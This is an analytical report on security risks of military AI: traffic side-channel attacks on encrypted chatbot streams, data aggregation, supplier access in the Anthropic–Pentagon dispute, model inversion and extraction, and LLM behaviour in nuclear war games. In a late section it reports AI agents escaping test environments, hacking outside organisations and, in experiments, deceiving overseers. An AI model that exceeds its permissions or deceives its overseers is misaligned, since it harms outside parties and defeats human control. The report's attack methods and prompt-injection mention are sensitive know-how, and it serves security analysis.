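| Defence | What it does | Combined score before | Combined score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Token batching | Sends tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
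| Packet injection | Inserts dummy packets at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Padding was tested on live traffic, while batching and packet injection were simulated on recorded traffic. Batching removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested, although some services that already batched tokens remained exposed. Packet injection did not slow the stream but doubled or tripled the traffic.

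Even small drops like these in the combined score can mean a large loss of precision when the target is rare. In the main experiment, a model that scored 93.4 per cent had a projected precision of only 2.3 per cent when the classifier tried to catch a tenth of the target conversations. This supports Microsoft's judgement that padding means the attack is no longer a practical risk, though the company was assessing its own product.

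Padding is not a complete defence, however. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that even with every token padded to the same length, speculative decoding made the number of tokens in each packet vary, and this variation was enough to identify prompts and responses with more than 50 per cent accuracy.

Cloudflare, which runs AI services for other companies, changed them after the 2024 work on token lengths. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to do so, and several never answered repeated messages. The paper's results all predate the fixes, so they do not show how exposed those four companies' services are now. Microsoft also advised users to choose providers with protections, turn off streaming, use a virtual private network and avoid discussing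 very sensitive subjects on untrusted networks.

### Agents and whole conversations

Other researchers have tried to recover more than a topic. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, identified which of 50 agents a person was using with an F1 score of 0.866 (the score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). They also guessed the occupations of 49 volunteers from the mix of agents each preferred. The correct occupation, out of 12 groups, was among their top three guesses 69 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, recovered on average about 70 per cent of the information in conversations with medical and legal applications. They found full defences in only one of seven common ways of deploying such applications. Their method assumes that the observer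 can use the same application as the victim and knows which model runs it.

### Closed-world tests

Most of these scores come from closed-world tests, in which every example belongs to a category the classifier learned. If Pouryousef and colleagues had tested their classifier on an eleventh model, it would have labeled that model as one of the ten it had learned. The classifier also received each exchange already separated from other traffic. An observer on a real network would first have to find the AI traffic among web pages, video and email, then work out where each exchange began and ended.

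Open-world tests include examples from outside the list, and their results are mixed. The agent-recognition scores of Zhang, Deng and colleagues fell only from above 0.85 to above 0.80 when they added unfamiliar agents. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), which studied agents' behaviour on web pages rather than their encrypted traffic, had results less favourable to the observer. Its scores for spotting unknown agents were mostly above 0.60, on a scale where 0.50 is chance. The agents that its classifiers named most easily from a fixed list were not the easiest to tell from unknown ones.

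Laboratory conditions helped in other ways. The ten models in the main test of Pouryousef and colleagues were small, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters each, and ran on a single server. Commercial services may spread much larger models over many machines, and their load changes through the day. For the agent runs, the researchers captured traffic inside the machine, so no busy network disturbed its timing.

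The classifier also transferred poorly when only the organisation of the team changed. When it was trained on teams with a planner and tested on teams without one, or the reverse, its accuracy in identifying the task fell from 83.0 to 52.0 per cent. That is still five times better than guessing, but an observer would be wrong almost half the time.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded fuller traffic from 3,114 runs by agents that searched the web, downloaded files and used tools, then tested 13 existing traffic analysis methods on it. The best method correctly identified which of five kinds of activity an agent was doing 72.7 per cent of the time. It often confused answering general questions with weighing scientific evidence, because both involve searching, reading and writing. The researchers also tested eight of the methods on identifying the individual step an agent was taking,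 out of 47 kinds, and none exceeded 46.2 per cent.

### When the target is rare

A classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of how well an observer can find rare exchanges. Suppose that 50,000 people on a network each have 20 exchanges with a language model in a day, a million in total. Ten of them are planning an operation, and each has ten exchanges about it, so 100 exchanges are relevant. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others would flag 95 relevant exchanges and about 20,000 irrelevant ones.

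This classifier is accurate about 98 per cent of the time, but it raises nearly 20,000 false alarms and 95 correct ones, so only about one alarm in 210 is correct. For half the alarms to be correct, it would have to flag no more than about one ordinary exchange in 10,500. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99 per cent accurate but useless.

The observer can identify the planners more reliably if the traffic shows which exchanges come from the same person. Someone with no part in the operation would set off an average of 0.4 false alarms a day, with about one chance in 26,000 of setting off five or more. Each planner would average almost ten alarms a day. Flagging everyone with at least five would therefore pick out all ten planners and about two other people. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be, since a person whose ordinary work resembles planning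 would trigger false alarms repeatedly.

Accuracy is a misleading measure of Li and colleagues' results because only 20 of their 209 test runs were malicious. A method that called every run harmless would score 90.4 per cent. All 13 methods scored above 90 per cent, but seven missed more than half of the malicious runs, including one that caught only 4 of the 20 and still scored 92.3 per cent. Several methods easily found agents attacking websites, which produces distinctive traffic, but missed agents writing malicious code, which produces traffic like that of ordinary programming.

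Some kinds of traffic analysis work even when the target is rare. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites tests on a real university network in which precision stayed above 93 per cent with 1,000 ordinary items for each target. That implies fewer than one false alarm per 13,000 or so ordinary items. The tests were for detecting traffic from anonymity tools, however, and detecting a type of software is probably easier than detecting the subject of a conversation.

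### What carries over to military networks

A military network may add link encryption on top of TLS. TLS encrypts each conversation separately, so an observer can see each stream on its own. Link encryption protects all traffic between two points, such as a headquarters and a data centre, so an outside observer sees one combined stream and cannot easily separate one person's exchange from another's. Most of the laboratory results depend on the observer being able to do this. Link encryption works best when many people are using the link, because at quiet times the combined stream may contain only one person's traffic.

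A constant-rate circuit closes that gap by sending the same amount of data whether or not anyone is using it, as the KW-26 teleprinter machines did during the Vietnam War. *RFC 9347* (Hopps, 2023), an internet standard, describes a modern version. The sender fills fixed-size packets and sends them at a fixed rate. Small messages share a packet, large ones spread over several, and padding fills any remaining space. If the circuit sends 100 packets of 1,000 bytes every second, a 6,000-byte question takes up about six of them. An observer counts 100 packets in that second whether or not anybody asked anything, so the traffic no longer reveals the sizes and timings that the classifiers used.

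The standard allows a strictly constant rate only where the user controls the whole path. On a shared network, the circuit must slow down during congestion. Hopps argues that these changes in speed reveal nothing about the protected traffic as long as that traffic is not causing the congestion. The standard also lets a sender vary the rate for other reasons, but does not specify how much that hides.

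US government security controls include the same idea. The text on myctrl.tools, a website that reproduces the controls, warns that changes in communication patterns can have intelligence value, and recommends encrypting links and transmitting in continuous, fixed or random patterns. The advice covers internal networks as well as external ones. Internal protection matters because the individual streams on a protected circuit separate again inside the headquarters or data centre, where an intruder or a compromised device could record them.

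Constant-rate circuits, like the KW-26, suit fixed sites better than forward units, because a radio that transmits continuously hides what a unit is asking the AI but makes the unit easier to find. Without constant-rate transmission, an observer might not need a classifier to learn that an operation is coming. If staff use AI much more heavily beforehand, the rise in traffic could be a warning, as the growing number of ADFGVX messages was in 1918.

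An adversary would also need labelled examples to learn from. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial chatbot and record thousands of labelled exchanges, but outsiders cannot do that with a model on a closed military network. They could practise on a public version of the same model, but the fingerprint depends on the whole deployed system, and the fall from 83 to 52 per cent shows how much results can worsen when the arrangement changes. This protects a closed network for a while, but perhaps not indefinitely, since radio analysts had no labelled examples either and managed by patient listening.

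No public source appears to document anyone inferring a model, a topic or an agent's task from a military system's encrypted traffic. The experiments used commercial services, openly available models and simulated or volunteer users. For commercial chatbots, iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the Whisper Leak attack outside the laboratory. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because victims rarely notice passive recording.

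## Who else can reach the data that military AI collects and processes?

Encryption protects data as it travels between machines, but a model normally needs readable text or images. An adversary who learns too little from recorded encrypted traffic can therefore look for places where the same information is readable. An armed force has to know which people and programs can open the data at each of these places, including its suppliers' staff and software.

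### Where the data goes

Suppose a logistics officer asks an AI assistant which units are short of spare parts. The prompt goes to a server, where software searches the force's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval. The model then writes an answer. The system may also write a log, an automatic record that can include the question, the passages and the answer, so the same facts may now be stored in several places. Usage records also show who used the service, when and how much.

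| Data | What it may contain | Who might be able to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor feeds | Video, images and positions | Analysts, network operators and companies that train models on the recordings |
| Prompts and uploaded files | Drafts, plans and anything the user pasted in | The platform's administrators and sometimes the supplier |
| Retrieved documents | Reports, orders and databases | Anyone whose assistant can search them |
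| Logs | Copies of prompts, passages and answers | System administrators, security staff and support contractors |
| Usage records | Names, times and amounts | Managers, billing staff and sometimes the supplier |

Usage records contain much the same facts that radio analysts spent weeks reconstructing. A listener in 1918 had to work out which headquarters was using a call sign, whereas a usage record usually includes the account holder's name.

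Who can read each kind of data depends on the contract and the system's design. Anthropic makes a version of Claude, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a monitoring tool gives each Claude Gov prompt a risk score and records it, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts.

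An AI chatbot depends on more suppliers than the company whose name is on it. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI in civil infrastructure such as power grids, define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run a system, including data sources, labelling, model files, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. They point out that a compromise of a shared part can affect otherwise unconnected organisations.

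Militaries deliberately share some data with companies, which need examples to build useful models. At an Army workshop, Colonel Chris Anderson told firms that the Army could offer them "our data and access to warfighters", Heininger reported. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that companies have also used Pentagon data for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on specialised examples. Outsiders can sometimes recover training data from the finished model.

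Data also moves between networks with different levels of secrecy. A model on a classified network may need new data from less secure ones, and joint command systems connect several services and allies. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network*, Finch argues that forces should check everything that passes between such networks. He works for a company that sells equipment for these checks, but the problem he describes exists whether or not his solution is the right one.

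### How harmless items add up

Aggregation means combining items that each reveal little into a collection that reveals a lot. A 2009 American executive order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone.

Suppose a unit has a 2 per cent chance of deploying abroad in any given month. An unusual order for tyres, a wave of cancelled leave and a run of requests to translate one particular language are each four times as likely before a deployment as at other times. The odds of deployment start at 1 to 49. If the signs are independent, each one multiplies those odds by four, so all three together raise the chance to about 57 per cent.

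| Signs seen | Odds of deployment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None counted | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| One | 4 to 49 | 8% |
| Two | 16 to 49 | 25% |
| Three | 64 to 49 | 57% |

Nobody would classify a tyre order, but an observer who had all three items would think deployment more likely than not. The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent. If the commander cancelled leave because the tyres arrived late, the cancelled leave adds no further evidence of deployment.

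Aggregating data used to take an analyst's time. An AI system with access to many data stores can do much of it on request, and may also do it without anyone intending it. Pentagon officials have warned that generative models could combine unclassified facts from their training data and output classified information, according to a report by congressional auditors that Cody cites.

Ed Vasko, who directs a cybersecurity institute at Boise State University, told an Air Force conference that the biggest attack surface was the volume of data that forces collect, more than the connections between systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Data that is never collected cannot leak, but the risk also depends on how many people can access what is collected. A large store that few people can open may be safer than a small one open to everyone.

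### The Strava map

The best-known military case of aggregation involved Strava, an app that lets runners and cyclists record their routes with a phone or watch. In November 2017 the company published a world map that combined about a billion activities and showed the busiest routes brightest. The map showed no names or dates, and Strava left out activities that users had marked private.

In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old Australian student, noticed that the map showed the outlines of military bases in countries such as Afghanistan and Syria. He wrote on Twitter that it was "not amazing for Op-Sec". Others soon began finding more sites.

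Only the combined record of many runs revealed a base to the public. If fifty soldiers jog round the same perimeter road three times a week, they make 7,800 trips a year, enough to show up as a bright loop on the map. In London or New York, that loop would disappear among thousands of other routes. In a remote part of Afghanistan, it stood out because few local people used the app, so foreign troops and aid workers accounted for most of the recorded activity.

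The map's value to an enemy is easy to exaggerate. Satellite photographs already showed many of the bases, and local people knew where they were. The map added the routes people used inside the bases and sometimes between them. It had no dates, so it could not show a particular patrol. However, Strava's public leaderboards listed the fastest named users on a given stretch, which might have helped an enemy identify people who had been there. No public source appears to link an attack to the map.

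Strava promised to work with governments and simplify its privacy settings. In August 2018 the Pentagon banned location features on personal and official devices in operational areas unless a commander approved their use. The ban addressed a weakness that privacy settings could not fix. Each user could decide whether to share a run, but nobody was responsible for what all the runs showed together, and removing names did not help when the location identified the group.

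### Do accumulated prompts reveal how planners think?

Lieutenant Colonel Clay Johnson, an Army strategist who teaches at the US National Defense University, argues in *An Emerging Risk* that AI prompts create a similar exposure, because each holds a fragment of its author's reasoning and many together form a "cognitive fingerprint". He imagines an officer taking a course who asks an AI for an essay on how China would respond to an allied exercise to resupply the Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The request shows one of the officer's concerns, and the follow-up questions show how the officer reasons about it. Johnson compares this to American football, where stealing one signal reveals a single play but stealing many reveals the opponent's whole approach.

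Clay Johnson makes this argument in an opinion article and cites no case of anyone harvesting military prompts. His main example is from 2023, when Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code and internal notes into ChatGPT. That incident shows that employees will put secrets into a chatbot, but it is little evidence about aggregation, because the code was sensitive on its own.

The argument holds only if an adversary can get the prompts. An officer who uses a personal account with a public chatbot leaves prompts with a company that has no agreement with the armed forces. Clay Johnson accepts that official platforms remove that problem, but replies that they gather the prompts of a large part of the force in one place. The evidence about Claude Gov suggests that a model's developer need not hold the prompts, since Anthropic could not read what its military users typed. An intruder in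 the department's own systems might still find them.

Access to the prompts matters only if they contain useful information. Cody cites research that people often disclose more to conversational software than to other people or to questionnaires, especially when the software seems anonymous and does not judge them. That research was about people talking about themselves, so it only indirectly supports the idea that planners reveal more than they intend. Most official use is probably routine drafting and summarising.

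The volume of prompts would once have hidden the few interesting ones, but it offers much less protection now that language models can read text cheaply. If half a million people each enter ten 100-word prompts a day, they produce 500 million words. If a small model costs 20 cents per million words to run, an intruder could sort them all for about $100. Searching readable text is also much easier than guessing a topic from packet sizes.

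The weakest step in the argument is inferring how officers think from their prompts. A student's essay question may reflect what a teacher set, and a staff officer may ask about an option in order to reject it. A prompt also records only what somebody asked, and the commander may have decided something else. Military colleges and journals already publish a great deal of officers' reasoning under their own names. An adversary might learn more from changes over time, such as a sudden rise in questions about one port, which would be a warning sign like the increases in radio traffic that used to precede an offensive. This narrower argument doesn't depend on knowing how officers think, and it is a reason to protect stored, readable prompts even if most of them are dull.

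In *Corporate AI as the Military's Weakest Link* (2026), an earlier essay in Small Wars Journal, Cody argues that the danger comes from habit, as temporary allowances become standard practice and certifications reassure leaders while everyday use spreads beyond what the rules foresaw. The soldiers who shared their runs on Strava fit that description, since sharing was an ordinary part of using the app, but for AI platforms it remains a prediction.

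### The Army's command prototype

In July 2025 the US Army awarded Anduril, a defence technology company, a nearly $100 million agreement to build a prototype of NGC2, the command system that the 4th Infantry Division later tested. Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* lists Palantir, Microsoft, Govini and Striveworks among Anduril's partners. The Defense Post reported that troops in the field could use NGC2 to reach planning tools, data and messages from wireless tablets.

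On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, signed an internal memo about its security, which Breaking Defense obtained. Chiulli wrote that the platform had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. A Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg (2025) quotes the memo's central complaint, "We cannot control who sees what". Chiulli added that the Army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure.

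Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’* summarises the findings behind that label. Any authorised user could reach all the data, the system did not log users' activity, and several third-party applications had serious flaws. Chiulli concluded that an adversary might gain lasting, undetectable access.

These faults make each other worse. If any account opens everything, an intruder needs only one, and without logs nobody can later establish what the intruder took. If 1,000 people use such a system and each account has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, and that one account exposes all the data. If the data were split into 20 compartments, each open to only 50 people, the chance of losing any particular compartment would be about 5 per cent. Accounts would be compromised just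 as often, but most thefts would expose only a small part of the data.

Anduril called the report "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, a claim that doesn't cover the other companies' applications or the system as a whole. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the Army had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work.

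These replies are plausible, since engineers often build a prototype's functions before its access controls and logging. The Army has published no new assessment that would let outsiders confirm the repairs. The memo is therefore strong evidence about the prototype in early September 2025 but weak evidence about NGC2 now.

Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and said Chiulli should have raised the concerns in a conversation, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). A written list of weaknesses would interest an enemy, and this one leaked. But a conversation leaves less for the next official to check, and without the memo neither Congress nor the public would have known what to ask.

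### What a supplier can see and change

A supplier might read what military users type or influence the model that answers them. American courts received evidence about both possibilities in 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate such surveillance. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might spy on or sabotage sensitive systems. He relied on two laws, so the company sued in two courts, as its appeal brief explained (Anthropic,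 2026).

Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during operations, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The company had presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it hands over a model it cannot view prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed Claude model does not learn from use or change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the department test before the department approves it. The government's lawyers backed away from the claim of secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department's remaining justification was its distrust of Anthropic,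 and Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them. She said the department remained free to choose another supplier.

The evidence about access came from Anthropic, which had an interest in the result. It is still fairly strong, because the government and its contractors run the systems and were well placed to contradict the company. But it covers only one developer and one arrangement. A cloud company that hosts a model keeps the data on its own machines, so its access may differ from that of a developer that delivers the model as a finished file.

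On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The vote was two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting, and the majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing work that the department considered authorised and necessary, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). He also raised the prospect of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

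The two rulings disagree about the law and the government's motives, but their accounts of the technology are partly compatible. Lin's findings concern a model already running on the department's systems, while Katsas's statement concerns design, which a developer controls before delivery. A supplier with no access to a deployed model can still decide what the next model will refuse to do.

Lin's order describes a mild example. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to correct this, and nothing in the record suggests malice. The episode shows that a developer's choices can obstruct a government user even when the developer has no connection to that user's computers. This is true of every developer, so the episode is poor evidence for singling out Anthropic.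 Hegseth's target of fielding new models within 30 days of release would make model changes more frequent and leave less time for testing.

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the Department of War may keep removing Claude from its systems. The dispute was mainly about control of the model, and there is little public evidence that a developer has read military data through a model.

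### Old networks and new agents

All this data travels over networks that are often much older than the AI. In a September 2026 speech, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said the armed forces had postponed maintenance for three decades "to our potential peril" (DefenseScoop, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*, 2026). He said the network, unlike a tank or a ship, had never counted as a weapon system that needs regular upkeep.

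Stanton said this matters more now because AI helps attackers combine small faults. Defenders used to repair critical vulnerabilities first and leave minor ones for later. An attacker with AI can link several minor ones to gain serious access, so leaving them unrepaired is now dangerous. He also said that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use before a repair exists, had grown tenfold. He gave no dates or source for the figure, but he is responsible for the network and has nothing obvious to gain by describing it as neglected.

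He was almost as wary of AI on the defending side. If an agent changes a network setting that its operators don't understand, it might cut off an infantryman's radio during a fight. He said he would not allow an agent on his network unless its users knew what it was doing.

AI agents need access to every system they act on. An assistant that answers questions about a manual needs the manual, while an agent that orders spare parts may need the stock database, the maintenance records, the supplier's website and the authority to spend money. Each permission is reasonable for the task, but few employees hold all of them together. An adversary who takes control of the agent, for example by prompt injection, gains all of its permissions.

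Pistillo and colleagues propose treating such models as insiders, a term security staff use for people with authorised access who might do harm deliberately or by accident. Most American rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the vetting and monitoring that apply to a clerk may not apply to an AI agent with the same access. The researchers recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and withdrawing their access if they misbehave.

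Much of their evidence comes from experiments designed to tempt models into leaking information, sabotaging work or deceiving their overseers, and they caution that such behaviour may not appear in normal use. By September 2026, however, several AI companies had disclosed that their own agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. Anthropic reported a fourth such incident that month, which its initial review had missed. None of the disclosures described in DefenseScoop's article involved a military network, but they show that an agent can exceed its permissions without an enemy's help, and that its owner may not notice at once.

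### Data centres as targets

An adversary can also attack the buildings that hold the data. In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Iranian drones struck data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The data centres were still offline six months later, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

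AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres, so that a fault in one should leave the others running. On 15 September, after an assessment, it announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that it also could not restore data in Bahrain, where several zones had been damaged. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) also reports the permanent loss.

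In July the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that it had targeted Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, and TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports a claim that cruise missiles destroyed the site. Amazon's statement supports the damage in general but not that description. The reports of the data loss do not mention military data at the sites, so the strikes are evidence that an enemy will attack commercial data centres in a war, but not that the strikes disrupted any military AI.

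A strike that destroys data makes it unavailable but doesn't give the attacker a copy. The usual protection is to keep copies in several places, which also creates more places to steal one from. Suppose each site independently has a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed and a 1 per cent chance of being broken into. Keeping three copies at separate sites instead of one reduces the chance of losing the data entirely from 5 per cent to about 1 in 8,000, but raises the chance that someone steals a copy from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent.

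The first of those results depends on the sites failing independently, and in Bahrain they did not. Separate zones protect against a fire or a power cut, but an enemy with drones can aim at several in the same region. Copies in another country would have been safer from the drones, but would have involved another set of operators and another government's laws.

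## Can an adversary learn how a military model behaves and predict it?

An adversary that cannot access a force's data may still be able to learn how the force's AI behaves. Radio analysts could exploit a habit if it repeated and they could collect enough examples of it. The routine of American refuelling tankers over Vietnam met both conditions.

A trained model seems well suited to this kind of prediction because its parameters stay fixed until someone retrains or replaces it. An adversary could watch how a military system responds in the field, test a commercial model from the same family, or capture or query the military model itself. Field observation shows how the real system behaves but provides few clean examples. The adversary can collect as many examples as it wants from a commercial model, though that model may behave differently from the military version.

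### Watching responses in the field

If a force responds to a certain kind of event 70 per cent of the time, an observer who has seen ten such events can estimate that rate only to within about 28 percentage points either way. After 100 events, the margin shrinks to about 9 points. The thousands of American strikes on Iran suggest that a war can supply that many examples. A force under attack also knows which of its own sites the attacker left alone, which a distant observer may not know.

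But the observer sees the behaviour of the whole chain from sensor to commander. A strike may follow from a model's ranking, an analyst's judgement, a commander's preference or the position of the nearest aircraft. Listeners could use the tankers' routine without knowing the reason for it, but the reason matters when something changes. For example, an observer who has mistaken a commander's habit for the model's behaviour will make bad forecasts once that commander leaves. No public source appears to describe an enemy working out a military model's rules in this way, though an enemy that had done so would have little reason to publish it.

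### Captured and copied models

An enemy may capture a model along with the drone or forward vehicle that carries it. The enemy could then use model inversion to learn what kinds of images its opponent had collected to train the model. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test to estimate this risk before a military deploys a model.

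The test applies published inversion techniques to an image classifier to produce artificial images for each of the classifier's categories. It scores what those images reveal on four measures and averages the scores. An average above 65 per cent counts as high risk and one below 55 per cent as low. In the first trial, which used three common classifier designs and ten categories of ordinary images, VGG16 was rated high risk, MobileNetV2 medium and ResNet50 low, so the choice of design may affect how much an adversary can learn from a captured model.

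They then trained a VGG16 classifier on five categories of military vehicle, including tanks and self-propelled artillery. They ran the test once with general-purpose tools and once with tools that they had tuned on the classifier's own training data:

| Measure | What it estimates | General tools | Tuned tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality loss | Whether a separate classifier puts the images in the right category | 100.0% | 97.0% |
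| Feature loss | Whether written descriptions of the images point to the right category | 14.6% | 27.7% |
| Label loss | Whether software can name the category from the images | 25.8% | 33.2% |
| Model stealing loss | How well a copy trained with the images does the same task | 23.3% | 26.3% |
| Average | Overall risk | 40.9% | 46.0% |

Even these averages overstate the leak. Shumaker and colleagues explain that the quality score is high because the process keeps only images that the captured classifier already labels correctly. The other three measures average about 21 per cent with general tools, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among five categories. Tuning raises that average to 29 per cent, but an adversary would not normally have the training data it requires.

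A more accurate military classifier might leak more than this one, so the low scores are weak evidence that military models in general leak little. This classifier labelled only about 70 per cent of its test images correctly, against 95 per cent for the VGG16 model trained on ordinary images, and the researchers think its poor accuracy is one reason it revealed less.

Model extraction means copying a model by querying it, which requires access to the model's answers but not to the machine it runs on. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues studied it in *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), for a military communications conference with NATO links. They worry that an enemy could use a copy to practice fooling the original without querying it again. Military networks increasingly connect many users and services to shared models, so an intruder might control several accounts at once.

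Their experiment used a small classifier of handwritten digits and an established defence that looks for unusual patterns in each user's queries. They measured how well the defence detected an extraction attempt, with a score that combines precision and recall:

| Situation | Combined score |
|---|---|
| All the hostile queries come from one user | 63.2% |
| The queries come from many users, and the defence judges each user separately | 0% |
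| The queries come from many users, and the defence examines them all together | 90.8% |
| The defence examines everything, but ordinary traffic surrounds the hostile queries | 2.0% |

Even in the easiest case, the defence caught fewer than half of the hostile queries. In the last case it caught nearly all of them, but about 99 of every 100 alarms were false, which is roughly what would happen if it flagged every query.

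Schwarzer and colleagues conclude that defenders should monitor the model as a whole and examine what information a set of queries would reveal, as well as the number and timing of the queries. The case against judging users one at a time is strong because it follows from how such a defence works and doesn't depend on the digit classifier. Their preferred alternative is still a proposal. The scores measure detection, not how closely the copy matched the original, so they give little idea of how hard it would be to copy a large military model.

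### Studying the public version

An adversary can study a commercial model without capturing anything. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that restricting access to the files of military-tuned models achieves little, because anyone can access the commercial models they are built on. Armed forces have since come to rely more on commercial models, as the growth of GenAI.mil shows.

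Anyone can collect enough examples of a public model's behavior by asking it the same question thousands of times. If the task is simple enough, researchers can even turn the answers into an explicit rule. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a tool that searches for useful programs, to derive readable models of how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. A military staff faces a different problem each time, so such a rule would be much harder to find and trust.

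War games, in which players choose moves for the sides in a simulated conflict, provide the best public evidence on whether language models have habits an adversary could learn. In 2024 studies, models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern, which would make them hard to predict. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) reported that models' decisions changed with the wording of the prompt and from one run to the next. The 2026 studies found clearer differences between models, but also much of the same instability.

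### Distinct tendencies, wrong forecasts

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn a model forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did what it announced in 84 per cent of low-level moves, but at higher levels it usually went further than announced. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did what it announced only about half the time, regardless of level.

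Payne sees parallels with an earlier generation of models, which he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros tested in repeated games for *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). After an opponent took advantage of its cooperation, the Google model cooperated on the next turn 9 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for OpenAI's and 63 per cent for Anthropic's.

An accurate reading of a model's tendency can still produce a wrong forecast, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In crises without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. In crises with a deadline, it won six of eight. Its median peak on an escalation scale that ends at 1,000 was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In one game, Claude was winning with a turn to go and took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude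 forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike, but still forecast a lesser move.

The reversal followed a pattern, since GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in only 17 per cent of the others. An opponent that had tested the model with and without deadlines would have been less surprised. But the opponent would have needed to know that deadlines mattered, and a real crisis has many other features that might matter as much. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

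*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, was a much larger test. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed by more than chance would explain. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

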